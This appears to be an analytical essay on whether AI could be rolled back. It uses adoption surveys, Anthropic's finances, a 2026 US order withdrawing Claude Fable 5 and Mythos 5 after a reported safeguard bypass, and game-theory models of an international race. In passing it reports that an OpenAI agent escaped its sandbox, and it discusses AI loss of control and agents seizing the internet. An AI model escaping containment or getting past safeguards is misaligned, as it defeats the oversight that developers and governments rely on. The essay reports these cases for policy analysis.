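Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, depending on the source. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) traces the highest figure to a McKinsey survey in which more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The survey counted an organisation as using AI if at least one department used it regularly. Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9 per cent of the American businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, which is too broad because Ramp's data cover only its own customers.

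The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The survey uses a representative sample, in which most firms are small. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports from the same survey that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine. Employees may also use AI without their employer reporting it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18 per cent of firms said they used any AI.

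Firms can use AI widely without depending on it heavily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites Census Bureau data from last winter, when 95.7 per cent of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment. Most of the people who did the work before AI therefore still had their jobs, and could presumably have gone back to doing it without AI.

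The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. If they are right, a general rollback in 2029 would lower the average firm's productivity by a little over 1 per cent, a serious loss but one that economies have absorbed before. Some firms, especially those that write software, would lose far more.

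Since Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since these surveys ended, its customers have probably changed more of their work around its products. Dependence seems to be shallow but deepening quickly, so each year of delay would increase the economic losses from a rollback.

### The money committed to growth

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, meeting those commitments would take all of its revenue for about 13 years.

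Anthropic is counting on revenue growth to recoup what it has promised to spend on compute. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that this will require annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue rose 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. Three more quarters of growth at that rate would take it past $200 billion a year, but at 10 per cent a quarter, reaching that level would take about three years. A halt that slowed sales growth could therefore put the company in difficulty even if it kept all its customers.

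Suppliers that count on Anthropic's payments, including Amazon, Google and Broadcom, would suffer too. Much of the wider American economy has come to depend on similar spending. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter, while investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4 per cent, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported an estimate that AI could account for about a third of growth. In November, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, put AI's contribution at about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

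Such estimates overstate what the United States would lose if the investment stopped, because many of the computers and chips are imported. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added. If Americans stopped buying the equipment, both investment and imports would fall, and Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the loss. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, where the lost work would be mainly American.

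Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose, for illustration, that AI investment equals 4 per cent of GDP and grows by 30 per cent in a year. Before imports, it adds 1.2 percentage points to growth. If it then stays at the new level, it adds nothing the following year, and if it instead falls by half, it subtracts about 2.5 points. A halt could therefore cause a recession if it led companies to stop building data centres, even if the existing ones kept running.

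The economist Dean Baker regards the AI boom as a bubble. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), he argues that rising share prices have driven the recent growth in consumer spending, so a collapse in AI shares would hurt shops and restaurants as well as builders. A halt to AI could trigger that collapse, though it could also happen without any government action.

He argues that rising share prices have driven the recent growth in consumer spending, so a collapse in AI shares would hurt shops and restaurants as well as builders. The collapse could come without any government action, but a halt could set it off.

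Some of the loss would be temporary. Baker notes that the boom is drawing construction workers and chips away from other uses, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the boom has squeezed out home building too. After a halt, some of those workers and materials would go back to houses and factories, but this would take more than a quarter or two.

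AI companies would also have room to grow under a halt, since three-quarters of American businesses were not yet using AI in October. They would save the cost of training new frontier models. But they would face competition from open-weight models, which already match the best closed ones within months. If the leaders stopped improving their models, customers would soon have little reason to pay extra for them. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

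Governments could limit investors' losses by letting companies keep building data centres to run existing models. But Gan's model of a pause suggests that the extra chips would make cheating easier, which would weaken the agreement. CFC producers never posed this problem on such a scale, because nobody had committed hundreds of billions of dollars expecting CFC sales to multiply.

### What people would use instead

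The replacements for CFCs did the same job without most of the harm to the ozone layer. They cost more, and manufacturers had to redesign equipment, but the owner of a new refrigerator would not have noticed the difference. AI has substitutes for particular tasks, but one that keeps the benefit and removes the danger is much harder to find.

An older model is the easiest replacement for a new one, and it can be cheaper. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million tokens of output, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

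A narrow system, which does one kind of task, could replace a general model where the task is well defined, such as translating a document or looking for tumours in a scan. It could not easily replace a model used for varied work, such as drafting contracts and repairing spreadsheets, because the customer would need several systems and someone would have to build each one. Rules that allow narrow systems would preserve much of AI's value in medicine and science, but less of its value in office work.

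Ordinary software can do part of the office work that AI now does. Search engines find documents, and templates and formulas handle routine letters and accounts. People managed with these tools until late 2022 and could manage with them again after a general rollback, but they would lose the ability to describe an unfamiliar task in plain words and get a usable first attempt.

People could do most of the remaining work, but they are expensive. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Someone who wrote 1,000 words an hour for $30 an hour would take 750 hours to write that many and cost $22,500, or 450 times Fable 5's price. The real gap is smaller, because much of a model's output is intermediate working that nobody reads, and a person has to check the rest. Customers also wouldn't pay the full difference, because they would go without many of the tasks, as they did before AI made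 them cheap, and lose only what those tasks were worth to them.

| Level of reversal | Likely substitute | Would it do the same job? | Would the danger remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model withdrawal | An older or rival model | Nearly | Mostly |
| Use ban | A person or a narrow system, if the use is worth replacing | Depends on the use | Less for that use |
| Frontier halt | Today's models and new narrow systems | Yes for current work, no for what only future models could do | Existing dangers would, new ones would come later |
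| General rollback | Ordinary software and human labour | Partly, and at greater cost | Much less |

If the substitute delivers a share *r* of AI's benefit *B*, the lasting loss is (1 − *r*)*B*. If *B* is the 1.4 per cent productivity gain that executives expect, an older model that delivered 90 per cent of it would leave a loss of 0.14 per cent, while ordinary methods that delivered none of it would leave a loss of the whole 1.4 per cent. When only one model is withdrawn, the substitute can be so good that the loss hardly matters. But a substitute that can do nearly all of the useful work can usually do nearly all of the harmful work too; for example, a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for a thief.

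Developers use safeguards to try to separate AI's dangerous uses from its other uses. A model that refuses dangerous requests and answers the rest may be the closest AI equivalent to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. In June 2026, the US government doubted that one such model was safe enough.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, putting Fable on general sale with strong safeguards and limiting Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to trusted organisations for defending computer systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through this restricted release.

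Late on 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos or Fable. The order included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available, Stocktwits reported. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

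#### Two accounts of the danger

The order came after Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. But Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce the attack demonstration in Amazon's report, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and cheaper models. It also says the method gave access only to routine defensive work, not to the hacking skills that make Mythos unusual.

The government described a more serious risk but published little evidence for it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could get around the safeguards. FutureSearch reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem, which he called "easily resolved". FutureSearch also mentions a Semafor report of suspicions that Chinese laboratories were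 distilling the model. If distillation was the real worry, Anthropic's test was irrelevant, because a company can learn a great deal from a strong model's answers without asking it to hack anything.

The test does not settle the dispute even on hacking, because the government could still have feared that someone would extend the method and reach the skills that only Mythos had. Anthropic denies that the method exposed those skills, and says government testers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extremely strong. That makes its account more convincing on the public evidence, though Anthropic has the most to lose and the government has not released the evidence that might contradict it.

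Outside lawyers were more concerned with whether the order was legal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and called its breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later identified two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

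Mayer Brown found the use of these powers novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that authority. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

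#### What the order removed, and why it ended

Most customers lost Fable after three days of access. Few could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, and customers could go back to the Opus models they had used the week before. The organisations that used Mythos for defence probably lost more, because no other model matched it at finding flaws. Some were without it for two weeks. Attackers also lost access to Fable, but they still had access to the skill shown in the demonstration that prompted the order.

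FutureSearch judged that the order barely affected Anthropic's business. Its median forecast of the company's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming tool, ran on models that the order did not affect. It cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from 88 to 78 per cent. Anthropic priced its share sale on 18 November 2026. These forecasts were one forecaster's judgements, but they fit the company's strong sales in the following quarter.

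The withdrawal ended when the two sides agreed on a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the product became safer but slightly worse to use. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and share information about misuse.

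Other pressures probably helped. The order had an uncertain legal basis, and critics complained that it hurt the United States in its race with China. When the government partly cleared Mythos, a Commerce Department spokesman said officials had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI", according to Wingrove and Metz. None of these pressures required customers to depend on Fable. A government that wants its companies to lead has its own reason to restore a frontier model.

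The order's effects went beyond the two models. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of government-approved partners. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) quoted the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky as saying that every company building frontier models was now "at the mercy of the government". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that similar orders could follow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. If AI companies build such checks, the next order could exclude foreigners without cutting off Americans, which would make withdrawals less disruptive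 at home and perhaps more frequent.

### Italy without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much data for training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

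The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers relied on the chatbot. Their 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing website GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for tools to get around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

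Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and reached a different result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first result therefore seems a poor measure of how much programmers depended on AI, because it may mainly reflect the two days they spent looking for a way around the block.

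A company that runs a closed model can withdraw it everywhere at once, while a national ban leaves it running in other countries. People could therefore easily get around Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Someone in Milan could use a virtual private network to appear to be in Paris, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, remained available in Italy. A virtual private network could not give anyone access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched it off worldwide.

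### When a better model is a poor substitute

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for commercial reasons. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Many users protested, although GPT-5 did better on most tests. Some had built their work around how the older model behaved, and others had grown attached to its warmer tone. The next day Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

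For these users, the better model was a poor substitute because they valued something the tests did not measure. Refrigerator owners were not attached to a particular gas in this way. Companion chatbots may therefore be harder to withdraw than their small share of the economy suggests, because users can feel that they have lost a friend.

In February 2026, OpenAI again removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with about two weeks' notice. By then, according to the company, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day. Some users still objected, but this time OpenAI did not restore it. Six months with the successor had reduced dependence on GPT-4o more than a sudden replacement could.

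### A permanent withdrawal

Except for the final removal of GPT-4o, these withdrawals lasted from about a day to four weeks, and most customers had reason to hope the service would return. They could postpone work or use a worse tool for a while. They did not have to hire staff, redesign products or write off a data centre. GPT-4o's users had a close substitute, but a permanent withdrawal without one would force those decisions, so estimates based on a few weeks of disruption could greatly understate its total cost.

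A lasting withdrawal of AI could cause smaller economic losses per week than a short one, once people had adapted. Electronics makers found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs, but only because they expected the phase-out to last. Companies have little reason to develop a substitute for a service that will probably be back next month, just as DuPont put little effort into replacements until it expected regulation. Short withdrawals are therefore better evidence of the losses from disruption than of the losses from living without AI.

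In every case, users also had other AI models to turn to. Fable's customers had Opus, Italians had Bing, and GPT-4o's users had GPT-5. A general rollback would remove all of these together. That has not been tried, so the successful withdrawal of one model does little to refute the claim that people never abandon a technology this valuable.

A short withdrawal of AI also cannot show how people's ability to work without it changes over time. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres adopted AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. If such losses are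 common, people will become less able to replace AI the longer they use it, and new workers may never learn the skills that a rollback would require.

Hospitals and other essential services could slow this loss by regularly practising without AI. Airlines already train pilots to fly by hand for similar reasons. Practice would use up some of the time AI saves, but it would help during an ordinary outage, so an organisation could justify it without believing a rollback was likely.

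## Whether governments and the public see the same harm

Chemists and manufacturers argued for years about whether CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, but they were arguing about the same harm, and the obvious remedy was to stop releasing the gases. Leaded petrol was similar once doctors could measure lead in children's blood. People who worry about AI have a much wider range of harms in mind. Some expect to lose their jobs, while others fear cyberattacks, a few companies or governments with too much power, or AI that nobody can control. A rollback requires people to want the same thing stopped, and they can all be alarmed without agreeing on what that is.

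| Fear | Remedies that fit it | What a frontier halt would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Limits on automation, support for displaced workers | Current models, and narrow systems such as self-driving lorries |
| Cyberattack | Better defences, stronger safeguards, fewer open-weight models | Open-weight models that can already hack |
| Concentrated power | Competition law, public oversight, more open-weight models | The leading companies' control of the best models |
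| Loss of control | A halt or a slowdown at the frontier | Existing models, which most supporters of a halt would keep |

Some of these remedies conflict. People afraid of hackers may want fewer open-weight models, while people afraid of monopoly may want more. An international halt suits people who fear losing control of AI, but Carlsmith warned that it could also put a few governments in charge of the most powerful AI.

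### What the public worries about

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. They found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, at 76 per cent compared with 54 per cent.

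*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. If both shares were 80 per cent, at least 60 per cent of adults must have chosen both, so most people who cared about jobs also cared about control.

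This agreement is weaker than it looks, because people could call every goal important without choosing between them. "Human control" can also mean anything from a doctor checking a diagnosis to preventing an AI takeover. The parties disagreed more about other goals. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. The poll also began twelve days after several AI leaders called for a slower pace, so some of the concern may have been a reaction to that news.

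The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed had quite different concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A teacher in Utah wanted protection for children and for privacy, and a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico feared that AI would make people lazy but wasn't bothered by its speed. A few interviews can't represent the country, but Theusch's case shows that a proposed remedy can fail to address what a person fears. Yudkowsky and Soares would still allow self-driving cars, so their ban on superintelligence might do nothing about his main concern.

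Any strong measure would also need a government that people trust to carry it out. Only 31 per cent of adults approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job.

Concern varies widely between countries. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed adults in 25 countries. A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

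A global halt would need China's agreement, but Pew did not survey China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. People who answer online surveys in China tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. These surveys came before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed opinion.

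### What the developers asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that companies may soon automate AI research and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such research, but they did not ask anyone to slow it yet. By 29 July the letter had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

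The signers gave different reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Dawn Song of Meta warned that agents that can find and exploit software flaws could make large cyberattacks possible. Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a race with no assurance that the technology would serve the public interest. They could all sign because the letter asked only for the option to slow down. People who fear different things will probably find it harder to agree on when to use that option. Signing was voluntary, so the letter can't show what most employees think.

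The heads of several companies went further on 12 September. Within nine hours of Amodei publishing his call for a slower pace, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had endorsed it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The case for slowing down rested mainly on loss of control. Amodei also listed bioterrorism, cyberattacks and economic disruption as risks, but both his reasons for changing his mind concerned AI that escapes human understanding or control.

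Other industry leaders did not see a harm that called for joint action. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that each company already has the incentive to train its models safely and faces "significant liability" if it doesn't. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang wanted AI companies to "run as fast as they can", which would obviously benefit Nvidia.

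Zuckerberg's argument is reasonable for ordinary damage, which a company can expect to pay for, but much weaker for the disasters that the letter's signers fear. A company can't pay more than everything it owns, so liability gives it little reason to avoid damage beyond that amount.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Karpf both thought a plan meant to prevent one harm could cause another. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but said a handful of organisations must not control it. Karpf had a similar worry about letting the companies regulate themselves.

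David Sacks doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were sincere. He dared them to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call would look like an attempt to write rules in their own favour. OpenAI paused its frontier training eight days later, but only after one of its agents had escaped its sandbox. Altman had said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That is some evidence of sincerity, since a share sale could have raised a great deal of money.

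### What Washington and Beijing fear

Trump has changed his position less than his remarks suggest. On 13 September he told reporters that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but complained that "negative forces" were warning of things that would never happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

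He had therefore accepted the idea of guardrails before he used the word "hoax". The clearer change was that his government began to act. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These measures suit a government that wants to win the AI race with fewer accidents.

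Some members of Congress want much more. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, a danger close to the one the employees described. Casar and the employees both fear a loss of control, but he wants to ban this kind of AI, while they want only the means to slow its development.

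Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to Amodei's call by criticising the people who made it, saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit. The Chinese government also recognises that AI is risky. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, note that the head of its Ministry of State Security had recently urged faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. But China's leaders want to manage those risks while continuing to develop AI, and they promote the open-weight models that an agreement might have to restrict.

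Each country also regards the other's success as a harm in itself. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Chinese officials complain that the United States is trying to hold their country back. CFCs did not divide governments in this way, because making more of them gave no country military power over another.

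The United States and China should find it easiest to agree where both fear the same third party. ABC News reports that Amodei considered a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible international deal. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. A terrorist with a biological weapon threatens China as much as the United States, whereas a speed limit would slow work on a capability that each government hopes to have first.

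### Wanting AI slower and wanting it gone

Few of these people have asked for a rollback. AP-NORC asked about speed, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be happy to keep the AI that exists. The teacher in Utah regularly uses AI to create assignments, although she is deeply worried about what it does to children. Altman said progress would remain rapid even with pacing. The employees want an option to buy time, which would be useful only if development later continued.

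The Sanders and Casar bill may be an exception. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill would cover systems already in use. If so, it would require at least a partial rollback, and the public's response to losing those systems would be a better guide to its feasibility than the 64 per cent. Pollsters could also ask people directly whether they would give up the AI tools they use now, and what losses they would accept in doing so.

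### When fear of the same risk makes restraint rational

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence may be less hopeless than that, because a country that wins could still destroy itself.

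In his example, a country believes there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and 60 per cent if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent. If the rival is rushing, the country has a reason to rush too, since finishing first lowers the risk and gives it more influence over the future. But if the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. The country may well decide that leading the world isn't worth an extra 40 percentage points of risk.

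That depends on how much it wants to lead. For illustration, suppose it values a surviving world that it leads at 1, one that its rival leads at 0.5, and one in which neither rushed at 0.75. Extinction is worth 0. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The average value of each outcome is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the world that survives. The top row of the table uses Carlsmith's risks. The row below reduces all three risks in proportion, so that building first carries a 20 per cent risk. The bottom row sets them to zero.

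| Risk the country sees in building first | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 0% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

At 50 per cent, the country wants to do whatever its rival does. It gets 0.68 from holding back with the rival and 0.50 from racing alone, but it would rather race than be the only one to stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates. Holding back is the better choice if the country thinks its rival is more than about 46 per cent likely to do the same.

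If the country sees a 20 per cent risk in building first, it would race even if its rival stopped. It would still accept an agreement that bound both sides, since it values that outcome at 0.72 and a race at 0.59, but somebody would have to enforce the agreement. With these values, the country faces this prisoner's dilemma until the risk it sees reaches about 29 per cent. Above that, it would stop if its rival did.

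A country that sees no risk has no reason to sign. A joint slowdown is worth 0.75 to it, the same as it expects from a race, and any benefit it loses through the delay makes the slowdown worse than the race. Inspections wouldn't change its mind, as with the state that wants to win in the earlier toy example. Knowing this, the frightened country would race too, though it would have avoided a race if the other government had also seen the risk.

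Carlsmith makes the same point about an actor who does not believe in the risk, and adds that leaders may have mistaken beliefs or act irrationally. He also describes a more hopeful case, in which each country's system might fail for separate reasons. If both countries built superintelligence, humanity would survive only 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4). A race would then be worth 0.15 in the example, less than the 0.20 from holding back alone, so the country would stop even if its rival did not.

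The United States and China are hard to place in any one row, because neither government has published an estimate of the risk and people inside each disagree. But Trump has dismissed the risk of extinction, which puts him much nearer the bottom row than the top. Some of the people who want a halt should therefore work on evidence of danger that a sceptical government would accept.

### Whether a disaster would bring agreement

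Many people who want stricter control of AI expect a visible disaster to change minds. The Antarctic ozone hole helped change minds about CFCs. Disaster also preceded agreement on nuclear safety: five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, countries on both sides of the Cold War adopted a treaty requiring them to warn one another of nuclear accidents. In the model above, a disaster that raised a sceptic's estimate of the risk from zero to 40 per cent would make it hold back if its rival did.

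However, a disaster can also make governments want the technology as a weapon. The Soviet Union had only a small atomic bomb programme before August 1945, and Stalin made it an urgent priority within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. A swarm of AI agents that took over the internet would frighten governments, but they would also see what such a swarm could do to an enemy. Each might conclude that it needed one before its rival had one.

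A disaster can also increase mistrust. Suppose the country in the top row blames its rival and values a world led by that rival at only 0.1. If it values a world in which neither rushed at 0.55, midway between leading and having its rival lead, a joint slowdown is worth 0.495, slightly less than the 0.50 from racing alone. It would race even though it still believed the risk of extinction was 50 per cent. After a cyberattack, it would be hard to establish who was to blame, because investigators might not know for weeks whether an AI had acted on its own or on someone's orders.

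OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was a small test of these arguments. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, but two months later Zuckerberg, Huang and Trump still opposed one. Amodei acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and it did little economic damage. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted by ABC News, said that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate serious AI failures. Deaths would probably change that, at least for the kind of AI that caused them.

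Judging by past disasters, an accident that plainly harmed the country responsible would be more likely to produce cooperation than an attack that harmed its enemies. Governments might still draw different conclusions from the same accident. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany set a deadline for closing all its nuclear reactors, while China suspended approvals for new ones but resumed them in 2012.

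Governments would also probably remove only what they blamed, as the US Commerce Department did in the much smaller scare over Claude Fable 5. After a disaster, a government might withdraw every model of similar ability or ban agents from critical networks. A general rollback would also take AI away from hospitals and offices that had nothing to do with the disaster.
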